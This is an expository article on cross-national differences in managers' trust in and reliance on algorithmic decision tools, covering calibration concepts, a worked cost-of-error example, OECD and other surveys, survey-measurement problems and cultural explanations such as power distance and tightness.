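# Why organisations in different countries trust algorithmic decisions differently

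## What it means to trust an algorithm too much or too little

An algorithmic decision is a decision that software makes, or that a person makes on the software's recommendation. Organisations use such software to set prices, screen job applicants, approve loans, plan shifts and rate employees' work. Managers in different countries report very different levels of trust in it, and their organisations give it different amounts of authority, from letting it decide alone to treating its output as one opinion among several. Researchers have attributed these differences to national culture, experience with the tools, law and institutions, and marketing by the companies that sell the software. Testing any of these explanations requires defining trust and establishing when a manager has too much or too little of it.

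The Spanish clothing retailer Zara gave the same pricing software to its managers for many countries. Each week of the end-of-season sales, the software recommended a price for every category of clothing, aiming to bring in the most revenue. The manager for each country could accept the price or overrule it. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, studied these choices across 56 countries in the winter 2010 sales. Managers adopted the recommended price in 61.0% of cases in countries where Zara owned the shops, and in 46.4% of cases where a franchise company ran them. When managers in either group overruled the software, they usually set a lower price than it recommended.

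The two percentages alone cannot show whether the franchise managers trusted the tool too little. Other evidence does suggest it. A pilot in two countries had raised clearance revenue by 5.8%, and Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca trace many of the overrides to managers' habit of using an old rule of thumb, which cut prices whenever stock looked likely to outlast the sale. But the percentages don't measure how often the recommended price was the best one in each country, and a manager who accepted a price may already have had it in mind. The two groups also worked under different conditions. The managers for Zara's own shops had to use the tool and sat together at headquarters in Spain, so the person who set French prices worked among Spanish colleagues. Franchise companies made their own pricing decisions and could ignore the tool altogether, so the gap may have little to do with nationality.

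### Trust, reliance and calibration

Much of the vocabulary for such cases comes from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people work with automated systems. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Beliefs about the agent shape this attitude, which shapes what the person intends to do and, if circumstances allow, what they do. Surveys usually measure trust early in this sequence, as a person's stated or felt willingness to depend on a system's output. Reliance is what the person then does, and researchers measure it by how often the person follows the output.

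How much people trust a system does not fully determine how much they rely on it. An operator may trust a system but lack the time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that someone with little trust in a system may have no choice but to rely on it.

A system's trustworthiness is what it can actually do, and people's trust in it is calibrated when that trust matches how reliable the system is for the task at hand. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds this reliability and "distrust" for trust that falls short of it. Their example of overtrust is the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of distrust is operators in some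 paper mills who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit the machines could have provided.

Calibration also involves more than the overall level of trust. A person's trust has what Lee and See call poor resolution if it barely changes when the system's capability changes a great deal. It has low functional specificity if the person trusts every function of the system equally. A manager might trust a credit tool the right amount on average, but too much for small businesses and too little for salaried applicants.

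Automation bias means following a system's output more than its reliability warrants. In a classic aviation experiment that simulated an engine fire, an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning, and 75% of them did so, compared with 25% of pilots using a traditional checklist. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) recounts the experiment and distinguishes a weak form of the bias, in which people never look at evidence that contradicts the system, from a strong form, in which they look at it and defer to the system anyway. Both forms require that contrary evidence was within reach, so following a bad recommendation without any such evidence does not count as bias. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and found the bias in novices and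 experts, in individuals and teams, and found it resistant to training and instructions.

Algorithm aversion, the opposite error, is rejecting a system's output more than its reliability warrants. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named it in *Algorithm Aversion*. In the first of their five studies, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers and forecast how well past applicants had done. Some first saw a statistical model's forecasts for 15 applicants next to the true results, while others saw their own forecasts, both, or neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own for ten more applicants. People who had seen the model's forecasts, including its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat them.

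Participants in that experiment clearly trusted the model too little. It outperformed the human forecasters in all five studies, and in the first study each accurate forecast earned the same one dollar, so people who bet on their own forecasts earned less on average. Firms seldom face such simple stakes, and when the stakes vary, choosing one's own forecast over the model's may not be a mistake.

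### Two firms and one tool

Suppose two firms in different countries use the same tool on 1,000 cases each, and it is right in 800 of each firm's cases. Each case has two possible answers, so a manager who rejects a recommendation is right exactly when the tool is wrong. Firm A's managers follow 95% of the right recommendations and 90% of the wrong ones. Firm B's managers follow 70% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones.

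| | Firm A | Firm B | A firm that always follows the tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right recommendations followed | 760 | 560 | 800 |
| Right recommendations rejected | 40 | 240 | 0 |
| Wrong recommendations followed | 180 | 40 | 200 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 20 | 160 | 0 |
| Correct decisions | 780 | 720 | 800 |

Firm A makes more correct decisions than firm B, 780 to 720. But A accepts 180 of the tool's wrong recommendations and B only 40, while B rejects 240 good recommendations and A only 40. Which firm uses the tool better depends on how much worse it is to accept a wrong recommendation than to reject a good one.

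Let a wrongly rejected good recommendation cost 1 and a followed error cost c. Firm A's mistakes then cost 40 + 180c and Firm B's cost 240 + 40c. B comes out ahead when 140c exceeds 200, that is, when c is above about 1.43. In general, if the tool's accuracy is p, the break-even value is

c = p(0.95 − 0.70) / ((1 − p)(0.90 − 0.20))

The numerator is the share of all cases in which A follows a good recommendation that B would have rejected. The denominator is the share in which A follows a bad one that B would have rejected. When p is 0.8, the ratio is 0.20 / 0.14, or 1.43. B's caution is therefore better than A's compliance if following a bad recommendation does one and a half times as much harm as rejecting a good one, even though B gets 60 more decisions wrong.

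By the same formula, the answer changes quickly with the tool's accuracy. At 95% accuracy, if neither firm changed its habits, following a wrong recommendation would have to do almost seven times as much harm as rejecting a good one before B's caution was worthwhile. At 60% accuracy, it would have to do only a little more than half as much harm. A tool built on data from one country may well be less accurate in another, so the same rate of overruling could be sensible in one and wasteful in the other.

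The last column of the table shows that following the tool every time gives 800 correct decisions, more than Firm A or Firm B achieves. Firm A's staff overrule the tool 60 times and are wrong in 40 of those cases. Their interventions therefore reduce losses only if c, the cost of following a wrong recommendation relative to rejecting a good one, is above 2, and Firm B does better still at that level. Firm A is not the best of the three at any value of c. Always following the tool is best when c is below 1.5, and Firm B is best when c is between 1.5 and 14. Above 14, a firm would lose less by rejecting every recommendation.

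Under the usual definition, reliance is appropriate when a person follows right advice and rejects wrong advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) shows that this definition can contradict itself, and Firm A is a small example. A does worse than the tool alone, which suggests that its managers rely on the tool too little. Yet 180 of A's 220 mistakes come from accepting bad advice, which the usual definition counts as relying too much.

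To solve this, they measure mistakes by the loss they cause and split that loss in two. One part comes from following the tool too often or too seldom overall. The other, which they call discrimination loss, comes from failing to tell the cases where the tool is better from those where the person is. A's main problem is discrimination. Its managers follow wrong recommendations almost as often as right ones, so their overrides are a poor guide to which recommendations are wrong, while B's managers catch four errors in five. If both groups see the same files, B's record also implies that evidence against the bad recommendations was available, which is the condition Jovchevski and colleagues set for calling A's behaviour automation bias.

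### When the costs of error differ

In practice, one kind of error often costs more than 1.43 times as much as the other. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994), a set of 1,000 credit records for testing classification software, assigns a cost of 5 to classing a bad borrower as good and a cost of 1 to classing a good borrower as bad.

Those prices attach to the loan, whether the bank follows or overrules the tool, so their effect depends on what the tool advises. If all 1,000 recommendations were to lend, following a wrong one would mean lending to a bad borrower, and c would be 5. Firm A's mistakes would cost 940 and Firm B's 440. If all 1,000 were to refuse, following a wrong one would mean turning away a good customer, at a cost of 1, and overruling a correct one would mean lending to a bad borrower, at a cost of 5. Then c would fall to 0.2, and A's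 mistakes would cost 380 and B's 1,240. A bank with these prices should overrule approvals readily and refusals hardly ever, but a single figure for its trust in the tool would hide this sensible difference.

Two firms can therefore trust the same tool differently and both be right. A lender with thin margins loses more from one default than a lender with high interest rates does. Legal liability is another cost, and it varies by country. Not every difference is reasonable, though. Firm A in the example does badly whatever its errors cost. The Zara managers had an incentive tied to revenue, which the software was also maximising, so different error costs do little to justify their overrides. Lower trust in one country is a reason to ask about accuracy and error costs there before calling it aversion.

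### Why trust scores cannot show who is well calibrated

Cross-national surveys, such as the OECD's survey of employers, ask managers what they think of these tools, but a trust rating does not measure the tool's accuracy, the consequences of its errors or the manager's skill at spotting them. Suppose Firm C's managers follow the tool in 60% of cases, as B's do, but choose those cases at random. Both groups might give the same survey answer, but out of 1,000 decisions C would get 560 right and B 720. Matching the rate of reliance to the tool's accuracy is not enough either. Managers who followed an 80% accurate tool in a random 80% of cases would get 680 decisions right.

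People's stated trust in automation only partly predicts whether they use it. Lee and See found in the research they reviewed that people tend to use automation they trust and reject automation they distrust. But workload and confidence in one's own ability also affect what people do. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), a study based on interviews and on students thinking aloud, students doubted the competence of AI systems, citing invented facts and weak mathematics. They still relied on them heavily, partly because they found a machine socially easier to ask than a human expert. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 163 studies with 82,078 participants, reports that preference for AI over humans is stronger when studies measure attitudes than when they measure behaviour.

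People who trust automation highly do not necessarily use it carelessly. Lee and See describe an experiment in which the people who scored highest on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while the others detected 18.7%. This surprising result came from only one experimental condition, but it is a reason not to assume that a trusting population is gullible.

Asking managers to rate their own skill would not fill the gap. Verí (2026), in *Beyond AI Literacy*, pooled three studies that compared people's ratings of their own knowledge of AI with their test scores, and found a correlation of about 0.06. All three studies came from one research programme, so the figure is provisional, but it does not support the idea that managers who call themselves good judges of AI are good judges of it.

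A direct test of calibration needs a record, for each decision, of the person's initial judgement, the tool's advice, the person's final choice and the correct answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) distinguishes four cases. A person who is initially right may keep or change their answer after wrong advice, and a person who is initially wrong may do the same after right advice. When the person and the tool initially agree, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the tool. Zara's records do not include the managers' initial judgements, so the 61.0% figure measures agreement with the tool and is only a rough measure of reliance on it.

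### Managers, employees and the public

Trusting an algorithm also means different things to different people in an organisation. A manager who uses a tool can accept or overrule its advice and will have to answer for the result. Under algorithmic management, software fully or partly automates a manager's tasks of instructing, monitoring or evaluating workers. When software sets a driver's shifts, for example, the driver usually has no recommendation to accept or refuse. The driver's opinion of the software may partly reflect trust in the employer. Lee and See cite research that separates trust in a supervisor, which depends on the supervisor's perceived ability, integrity and benevolence, from trust in an organisation, which depends on whether people feel it supports them and treats them justly.

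Members of the public usually encounter algorithmic decisions as patients, customers or applicants. The same meta-analysis found that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and see no need for personal treatment, and prefer humans otherwise. The preference for humans was larger, at 0.50 standard deviations against 0.27 for AI. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) gives the example of patients, who often want a human doctor even where software identifies skin cancer more accurately, because they feel that a medical decision should take account of their own circumstances. A hospital manager choosing the same software has reason to care more about its error rate, and could report high trust in a system that patients distrust.

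Researchers sometimes study the public in place of professionals. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran an experiment on 9,000 adults in nine countries to study how people would use AI in national security. Participants identified aircraft with the help of a decision aid, and Horowitz and Kahn defended using the public because they saw no reason to expect soldiers to differ from anyone else on this task. The argument is reasonable there, but much weaker for a manager deciding on loans or dismissals, who knows the work, has a budget to protect and will be blamed for a bad decision.

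There is little evidence on how managers actually rely on algorithms. When Raees and Papangelis searched for experiments that measured appropriate reliance with objective data, they found 22, and 20 of those used novices.

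## What cross-national surveys of managers show

The most detailed evidence on how managers in different countries see these tools comes from a 2024 telephone survey by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. It covered 6,047 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States, all at firms with at least 20 employees. Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu (2025), in *Algorithmic Management in the Workplace*, weighted the answers to make them representative. The survey was about algorithmic management, so the results may not carry over to pricing software like Zara's or to credit scoring.

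Interviewers asked managers about 15 managerial tasks that software can partly or fully automate. Four involve instructing workers, such as drawing up shifts or assigning clients. Seven involve monitoring them, from recording their hours to analysing the tone of their calls and emails. The other four involve evaluating them, for example by setting targets or sanctioning poor performance. Managers said whether their workplace provided the software and, if it did, which tools they had used themselves in the past month (Riso, Adăscăliței and Oosterwijk, 2025, *Implications of algorithmic management for work, employment and social dialogue*, a review for the EU agency Eurofound).

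A firm counts as an adopter if it provides at least one of the 15 tools. The adoption rates below come from *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, the OECD's summary of the survey. The last row comes from *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*, a commentary by TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD.

| Share of firms with software that | United States | Four European countries | Japan |
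| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| does any of the 15 tasks | 90% | 79% | 40% |
| instructs workers | 90% | 69% | 25% |
| monitors workers | 90% | 67% | 32% |
| evaluates workers | 90% | 35% | 11% |
| monitors the content or tone of conversations | 55% | 6% | 8% |

The four European countries are close together, from 76% in Italy to 81% in France, so most of the variation lies between the United States, Europe and Japan. The European countries differ more on software that evaluates workers, which 27% of firms provide in Italy and 40% in France. According to the OECD's *AI and work*, 76% of American managers said their firm provided ten or more of the 15 tools. European firms most often provided three to five, and Japanese firms one.

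Fewer Japanese firms than European ones have any of this software, but the Japanese firms that do seem more willing to use it on employees' calls and emails. If the percentages in the last row describe all firms, about 20% of Japanese adopters monitor conversations, compared with 8% of European adopters and 61% of American ones.

Adoption rates do not measure trust. In every country, managers at firms without the tools most often gave high cost as their reason for not adopting them. Staff resistance came second in France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Spain, followed by concern for workers, while American managers put a lack of skills second. None of these reasons concerns whether the software's output is correct. A Japanese firm may think a scheduling tool is accurate and still find it too expensive, or expect its staff to object.

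### Benefits and problems that managers report

Managers mostly think the tools help them. In the OECD survey, 60% said the software had improved the quality of their decisions. Riso and colleagues give the European figures behind this: 65% of managers said they had more information, 58% that they decided faster and 39% that they had more autonomy. These are self-ratings, and a manager who decides faster with more data may feel better informed whether or not the decisions have improved.

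American managers commonly said that the tools reduce bias in decisions, while European and Japanese managers were more likely to say that the tools make no difference or increase it. This is the clearest national difference in attitude that the OECD reports, but combining "no difference" and "increase" may make European managers look more sceptical than they are. If 45% of a country's managers thought the tools reduced bias, 35% saw no change and 20% saw an increase, a majority would fall into the combined group, even though more than twice as many managers saw a reduction as saw an increase.

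The interviewers also asked managers who use the tools whether they had observed any of five problems at work: bias and discrimination, decisions whose logic they could not follow, unclear accountability when a decision is wrong, poor protection of workers' physical and mental health, and workers who did not know about the software. Nearly two-thirds had observed at least one. Unclear accountability was the most common, at 28%, followed by opaque logic and poor protection of health, at 27% each. The two-thirds figure therefore combines managers with different complaints.

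The OECD describes the survey as gathering information on "managers' trust in their outputs", but a manager can notice a problem with the software and still be willing to rely on its recommendations. One manager could follow a shift-planning tool every week without question and still report that nobody knows who is responsible when it fails, while another could ignore the tool and report none of the five problems. Of the five, only bias and opaque logic directly concern whether a recommendation should be followed.

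Nearly 90% of managers said their firm had some measure to govern the tools, such as risk assessments, audits, an ethics officer or a complaints channel. Guidelines were the most common, used by between 46% and 91% of firms. Managers at 63% of firms said the firm consulted workers or their representatives, though TUAC points out that these consultations mainly involved managers. The OECD calls for more research on whether the measures work, so managers do not necessarily catch more of the software's errors in countries where more firms have guidelines.

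### Why American managers report both more benefit and more problems

American managers have the most algorithmic tools and are the most likely to say that the tools reduce bias, but they are also the most likely to report problems with them. This is hard to explain if trust is a single quantity that a country has more or less of.

The two answers are compatible because they concern different things. A warehouse manager may believe that software rates the staff more fairly than shift supervisors did, and still not know who would be responsible if the software wrongly sanctioned someone. Lee and See call this high functional specificity, and it may be more accurate than general enthusiasm or suspicion.

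The number of tools managers use also affects how many problems they report. The OECD notes that concerns seem to be more common where managers use tools more intensively and where they use software to monitor and evaluate workers. If each tool gave a manager in any country an independent 10% chance of noticing a problem, the chance of reporting at least one would be 10% with one tool, 34% with four and 65% with ten. With more tools, American managers would report far more problems than Japanese managers without being any more critical of each tool.

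Another possible cause is that only users of the software answered these questions. Nine in ten firms in the United States use it, compared with four in ten in Japan, so the American users include many managers who would rather not have it. If firms tend to adopt the software when their managers are comfortable with it, the most sceptical Japanese managers work at firms without it and were not asked about problems. Audits could have a similar effect, since a firm that looks for faults in its software will find more of them.

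All of these explanations predict the American pattern, and national averages cannot distinguish between them. Comparing managers who have the same tools in different countries would help. If American managers with five scheduling and time-recording tools reported more problems than French managers with the same five, exposure could not be the whole explanation. The OECD's summary ranks the United States first for concerns but does not give each country's percentage, so the size of the American lead is unclear. Any ranking of the six countries by trust also depends on the question, because American managers look the most trusting on bias and the least trusting on problems.

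### Executives, employees and the public

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of senior executives about AI use and its effects, with the same questions put to nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. The survey ran between November 2025 and January 2026 through existing panels, three of them run by central banks. On average across the four countries, 69% of firms used AI. More than two-thirds of the executives used it themselves in a typical week, but the average was only 1.5 hours, and around nine in ten reported that AI had not yet affected employment or productivity at their firm.

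The executives expected more from the next three years, forecasting on average that AI would raise productivity by 1.4%. American executives forecast 2.25%, the highest of the four countries, which fits with American managers' favourable answers about bias in the OECD survey. But executives can forecast higher productivity without trusting any particular output, and the Americans could expect larger gains simply because their firms have invested more.

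Survey answers depend on the respondent's job as well as their country. In the American panel, 70% of respondents were chief executives, finance chiefs or other senior managers, compared with 87% in Australia and over 90% in Britain. Chief executives use AI more than other senior managers, so a panel with a larger share of them would report more use even if the countries did not differ. The mid-level managers the OECD interviewed have a different perspective, since much of the software they were asked about acts on the people who work for them.

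Employees view AI differently from executives and employers. The executives expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over three years, while American employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%. Riso and colleagues describe two small European Commission surveys from 2025 in which 61.8% of 158 employers said that algorithmic management had improved working time and productivity, but only 35% of 970 workers thought it had improved their productivity. Neither sample was representative and the questions were not identical. Even so, the difference is large enough that comparing one country's managers with another country's employees could suggest a national difference where none exists.

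A 2025 study of trust in AI by the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG surveyed about 48,000 people in 47 countries. The respondents were members of the public, many of them employees, so the results may not apply to managers. About three in five people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI systems, compared with about two in five in advanced economies. Respondents in emerging economies also reported more training and more benefits from AI.

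The OECD survey covers six countries and *Firm Data on AI* covers four. Together they cover eight, all advanced economies, so they cannot show whether managers in India or Brazil trust software more than managers in Germany do. The large gap in the Melbourne and KPMG study is between advanced and emerging economies, whereas the differences found in the surveys of managers are all among advanced economies.

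The study's use of online panels may also widen the gap between emerging and advanced economies. In poorer countries, people on these panels tend to be younger, better educated and more urban than the population as a whole, and so are probably more favourable to AI. In rich countries, where nearly everyone is online, the panels are closer to the general population.

Paid online panels are also risky for surveying managers, because people may lie about their jobs to qualify for payment. Yotzov and colleagues cite research in which impostors made up as much as 80% of respondents in such surveys. They do not pay their own panels, and staff recruit the American and British executives by telephone to confirm who they are.

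### What counts as using an algorithm

The OECD's adoption figures are much higher than those from other surveys. De Micheli, Dente and colleagues (2025), in *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace*, a study for the European Parliament, put four surveys from 2024 side by side. The OECD and the European Survey of Enterprises on New and Emerging Risks (ESENER) questioned firms, while the European Working Conditions Survey and a Eurobarometer poll questioned workers. These are their results for the four countries that all of them cover:

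| | OECD (firms) | ESENER (firms) | Working Conditions Survey (workers) | Eurobarometer (workers) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| France | 81% | 19.9% | 37.1% | 53.1% |
| Germany | 78% | 16.5% | 38.1% | 47.5% |
| Spain | 78% | 12.0% | 41.9% | 51.8% |
| Italy | 76% | 7.7% | 47.3% | 52.8% |

Both surveys of firms rank France first and Italy last, but the Working Conditions Survey reverses the order of the four countries. Both rankings could be right, since a few large employers could expose many workers to the software even if most firms in the country didn't use it. Anyone trying to explain why Italy is behind France would therefore first have to decide whether to compare the countries by firms or by workers.

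The wider comparison is no more stable, since De Micheli and colleagues found that countries' rankings do not correlate across the surveys. In the Working Conditions Survey, 70.1% of Danish workers reported algorithmic management, the highest figure in the EU, but in the Eurobarometer poll the figure was 47%, below the average of 51.3%. Some results are consistent, such as Greece ranking at or near the bottom in all three surveys that include it.

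Much of the difference in reported adoption between the two surveys comes from how they worded their questions. ESENER asked firms two yes-or-no questions: whether "machines, systems or computers" automatically allocate work or shifts, and whether they monitor workers' performance or behaviour. The OECD asked about each of 15 uses, and its definition includes software that collects data on workers without processing it. De Micheli and colleagues note that 44% of firms in the OECD's European sample use software to track working time, so a firm could apparently count as an adopter if it used little more than an electronic timesheet.

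Firm size explains less of the difference. Riso and colleagues point out that the OECD sample has larger firms than ESENER's, and larger firms do use more of this software. But only 28% of large companies in ESENER reported using it, still far below 79%.

Even the same answers can yield different rates. De Micheli and colleagues calculate from the Working Conditions Survey that algorithmic management affects 42.3% of EU workers. Riso and colleagues, using the same survey, report that 18% have a computer programme monitor their performance to a large or some extent, 16% have one allocate their tasks and 10% have one set their schedule. Together these groups could include at most 44% of workers, so a rate of 42.3% would require that hardly any worker experienced more than one of the three practices. The survey offered four answers from "to a large extent" to "not at all", and De Micheli and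 colleagues most likely counted weaker answers as a yes. Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026) uses the same three practices, so its results are also not comparable with the OECD's, which cover 15.

Yotzov and colleagues found that recent estimates of AI adoption differ by more than a factor of ten. For 2025, they cite 88% of organisations in a McKinsey survey and 18% of American businesses in a US Census Bureau survey. For the United Kingdom, they cite 9% of firms in 2023 and 49% in 2025, but these figures come from different sources, so it is impossible to tell how much of the rise is growth in adoption and how much is due to the change of survey.

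The OECD survey's results can be compared across countries despite its broad definition, because managers in all six answered the same questions. But the more ordinary software a definition includes, the more the results reflect how far a country's firms have digitised their paperwork. The OECD describes Japan's business sector as less digitalised, and Japan's 40% may have more to do with that than with what Japanese managers think of algorithms.

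### Whether the same answer means the same thing

The way people answer questionnaires also varies between countries. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, which survey researchers call acquiescence. Others avoid the ends of a scale, or favour them. Researchers have long reported that Japanese respondents choose the middle of a scale more often than Americans do. Acquiescence alone could produce the American puzzle, because a manager who agrees readily will agree both that the software reduces bias and that accountability is unclear.

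The American answers on adoption fit this suspicion. The rate is 90% for any tool and for each of the three categories, so nearly every American adopter reported software that instructs, monitors and evaluates. Very few reported fewer than eight tools. American firms may buy large software packages that include all of these functions, or some managers may have said yes to most of a long list. Interviewers could test the second explanation by adding a plausible but nonexistent tool to the list and counting how many managers say their firm has it.

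Differences in how people answer surveys could explain the overall gap in adoption rates between Europe (79%) and the United States (90%). If managers' readiness to say yes follows a bell curve, a national habit that shifts the whole curve by half a standard deviation would raise Europe's 79% to roughly 90%.

Response style is a less convincing explanation for the gaps in particular kinds of software. Raising Europe's 69% for software that instructs workers to the American 90% would take a shift of about 0.8 standard deviations. The same shift would raise Europe's 6% for monitoring conversations to about 22%, compared with 55% in the United States, and its 35% for software that evaluates workers to about 66%, compared with 90%. So even if response style explained the whole gap in instruction tools, American firms would still appear to use the more intrusive monitoring and evaluation tools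 much more. Response style could not easily explain Japan's lower adoption either, since raising its 40% to Europe's 79% would take a shift of about 1.1 standard deviations.

Habits of answering can distort responses about trust more than responses about adoption, because questions about adoption have a correct answer. Translation also makes responses about trust harder to compare. The six countries in the OECD survey have six main languages. French *confiance* covers both trust and confidence, which English separates. Japanese has *shinrai*, which is closer to relying on someone, and *shin'yō*, which is closer to crediting someone on their record. The translator's choice of word may decide whether a manager thinks of a relationship with a supplier or of an error rate. Concern about accountability is similarly hard to compare, because French *responsabilité* can mean accountability, responsibility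 or legal liability.

Survey researchers have a formal way to ask whether a scale works alike in two countries. They treat each answer as

answer = τ + λ × trust + error

Here trust is the attitude the researcher wants to measure, τ (tau) is the answer a person with average trust would give, and λ (lambda) is how much the answer changes as trust rises. If λ is the same in both countries, the scale has metric equivalence. If τ is the same as well, the scale also has scalar equivalence.

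Suppose the loading λ is the same in Japan and the United States, but the intercept τ is 2.6 on a five-point scale in Japan and 3.0 in the United States. A Japanese and an American manager with the same trust would then score 0.4 points apart on average, and a country ranking would show Americans as more trusting. Researchers can compare national averages only if scalar equivalence holds. Metric equivalence is enough to compare relationships, such as whether trained managers trust the tools more than untrained ones, and whether that difference is larger in one country than in the other.

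Checking for either kind of equivalence takes several questions about the same attitude, because with a single question researchers can't distinguish a different τ from a different level of trust. The OECD's five problems can't be used for this check because they concern different things. For example, there is no reason to expect managers' views on workers' health to be correlated with their views on who is accountable.

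Researchers can also correct for response style with an anchoring vignette, a short description that every manager reads and rates. For example, managers might read about a colleague who accepts nine out of ten recommendations from a tool that is right eight times out of ten, then rate how much that colleague trusts the tool. If Japanese managers rate the colleague lower than American managers do, they are using the scale differently, and researchers can adjust their ratings of their own trust. A vignette can also hold the quality of the tool constant. In an ordinary survey, a German manager and an American manager who both rate "the software you use" are rating different products, built on different data, and one of them may have the better tool.

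Researchers can attribute Japanese managers' lower trust in algorithms, compared with American managers, to culture only if the tools are of similar quality and the same survey score reflects the same level of trust in both countries (scalar equivalence). The OECD's published country averages don't establish either condition. Researchers can test whether managers with more experience of the tools trust them more by comparing managers within each country, since they share a language and, for the most part, a way of answering.

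## The view that national culture explains the differences

Airline pilots in different countries do nearly the same job in the same few models of aircraft, which allows a comparison that surveys of managers do not. Sherman, Helmreich and Merritt (1997), in *National Culture and Flight Deck Automation*, asked 5,879 pilots in 12 countries whether they agreed with 11 statements about cockpit automation. Among pilots who flew automated aircraft, the share who agreed with a statement differed across the countries by 53 percentage points on average. The gaps were widest on statements about preference and enthusiasm for automation.

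A pilot's country was a better guide to the pilot's attitude than the employer, or even the type of aircraft. The range across the 12 countries was on average four times the range across airlines in the same country, and about six times the gap between pilots of automated and standard aircraft. With a national range of 53 points, airlines would differ by about 13 points and the two groups of pilots by about 9.

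The fourfold figure overstates the contrast, because a range widens as the number of groups grows. Suppose each country supplied two airlines. If airlines differed as much as countries do, the range across 12 countries would still be about 2.9 times the range across two airlines. A ratio of four would then mean that countries are about 1.4 times as spread out as airlines. With three airlines per country, they would be about 2.1 times as spread out. Nationality would still matter more than the employer, but by much less than four to one.

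Sherman and colleagues described the national patterns using dimensions of culture that the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede developed from surveys of IBM employees. Hofstede scored each country on each dimension. Power distance is how far people accept that power is unequal and that juniors should not question their superiors. Individualism, the opposite of collectivism, is how far people put their own interests ahead of their group's. Uncertainty avoidance is how much people dislike ambiguity and want rules, and masculinity is how much they value competition over care.

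Hofstede's country scores might not apply to pilots, who share training, a language of work and a strong professional identity. Merritt (2000) tested this in *Culture in the Cockpit* with 9,400 pilots in 19 countries. Hofstede's own questions worked less well for pilots than questions Merritt chose for each dimension. With the chosen questions, the pilots' country scores correlated with Hofstede's at 0.96 for individualism, 0.87 for power distance, 0.75 for masculinity and 0.68 for uncertainty avoidance. Choosing the questions makes high correlations easier to obtain, so these figures may overstate the match, but they still suggest that a shared profession does not erase national differences.

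Researchers have tied power distance more closely to automation than any other cultural dimension. Helmreich, Wilhelm and colleagues report in *Culture, Error, and Crew Resource Management* that pilots from countries with high power distance liked automation more and were more likely to use it in all circumstances. They suggest that some cultures treat the computer as a high-status crew member whom nobody should question. On this account, a junior pilot who would not correct the captain might not correct the autopilot either. Helmreich and colleagues call this clearly inappropriate in many situations, so the pilots who like automation most could also be the most prone to automation bias.

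Their charts rank countries by power distance and by pilots' preference for and reliance on automation, and 17 countries appear in both rankings. The two rankings have a correlation of about 0.76, where 1 would mean the same order. The seven of these countries with the highest power distance (Cyprus, Malaysia, Mexico, South Korea, Brazil, Taiwan and the Philippines) are also the seven where pilots favour automation most. But the correlation is −0.04 within those seven and only 0.18 among the other ten, so power distance separates two groups of countries but does little to order the countries inside them. Most of the ten were richer than most of the seven, so wealth might separate the groups just as well.

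National regulation could also produce the pattern that Sherman and colleagues found. A country's aviation authority sets rules and approves training for all its airlines, which would make them resemble each other and differ from airlines abroad. Edwin Hutchins and colleagues later doubted that attitude surveys like this one reveal what pilots do in the cockpit.

It is also unclear whether high power distance should make managers trust algorithms more or less. Junior managers may defer to software that head office has installed, while senior managers in the same firm may resent software that contradicts them. *The association between national culture and AI readiness*, a comparison of countries' preparedness for AI, predicts that high power distance will hinder AI because centralised authority restricts communication and information sharing.

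### Tight and loose cultures

The most direct evidence on managers uses a different measure of culture, tightness, which is how strong a society's norms are and how little it tolerates departures from them. *Differences between tight and loose cultures* (Gelfand, Raver and colleagues, 2011) compared 33 nations on this measure. Gelfand distinguishes tightness from the older focus on values. Two societies could value hierarchy equally and still differ in how severely they treat someone who ignores it. *Culture and Business*, a review of cultural psychology, lists China, Germany, India, Japan and Singapore as tight cultures, and Australia, Brazil, Israel and the United States as loose ones.

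Cerar, Minbaeva and Nell (2026), in *Reliance on AI in Augmented Strategic Decision-Making*, applied the idea to 172 managers in seven countries. They ran a vignette study, in which participants respond to a written description of a situation. The managers made strategic decisions with advice from AI. Those from tighter cultures relied more on the advice, and more still where the government endorsed AI.

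In the proposed mechanism, people in a tight culture internalise rules that come down through a hierarchy, and they expect others to notice when they break one. Managers there take government endorsement of AI as a sign that the top of the hierarchy expects them to use it, so following AI advice becomes normal and defensible. In a loose culture, managers treat the same endorsement more like just another opinion. Managers in the two countries might judge the software equally accurate and still act differently, so this account differs from one based on trust alone.

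Hofstede's individualism dimension may offer a second explanation. Esade's *How reactions to AI are shaped by cultural differences* summarises a review by Barnes, Zhang and Valenzuela of research on cultural identity and AI. People in individualistic cultures tend to see AI as something outside themselves that threatens their autonomy and reduces them to a few variables. People in collectivist cultures are more likely to see it as an extension of the self and to regard uniform algorithmic decisions as fair. The research concerns consumers more than managers, but it could also apply to managers who take pride in their own judgement.

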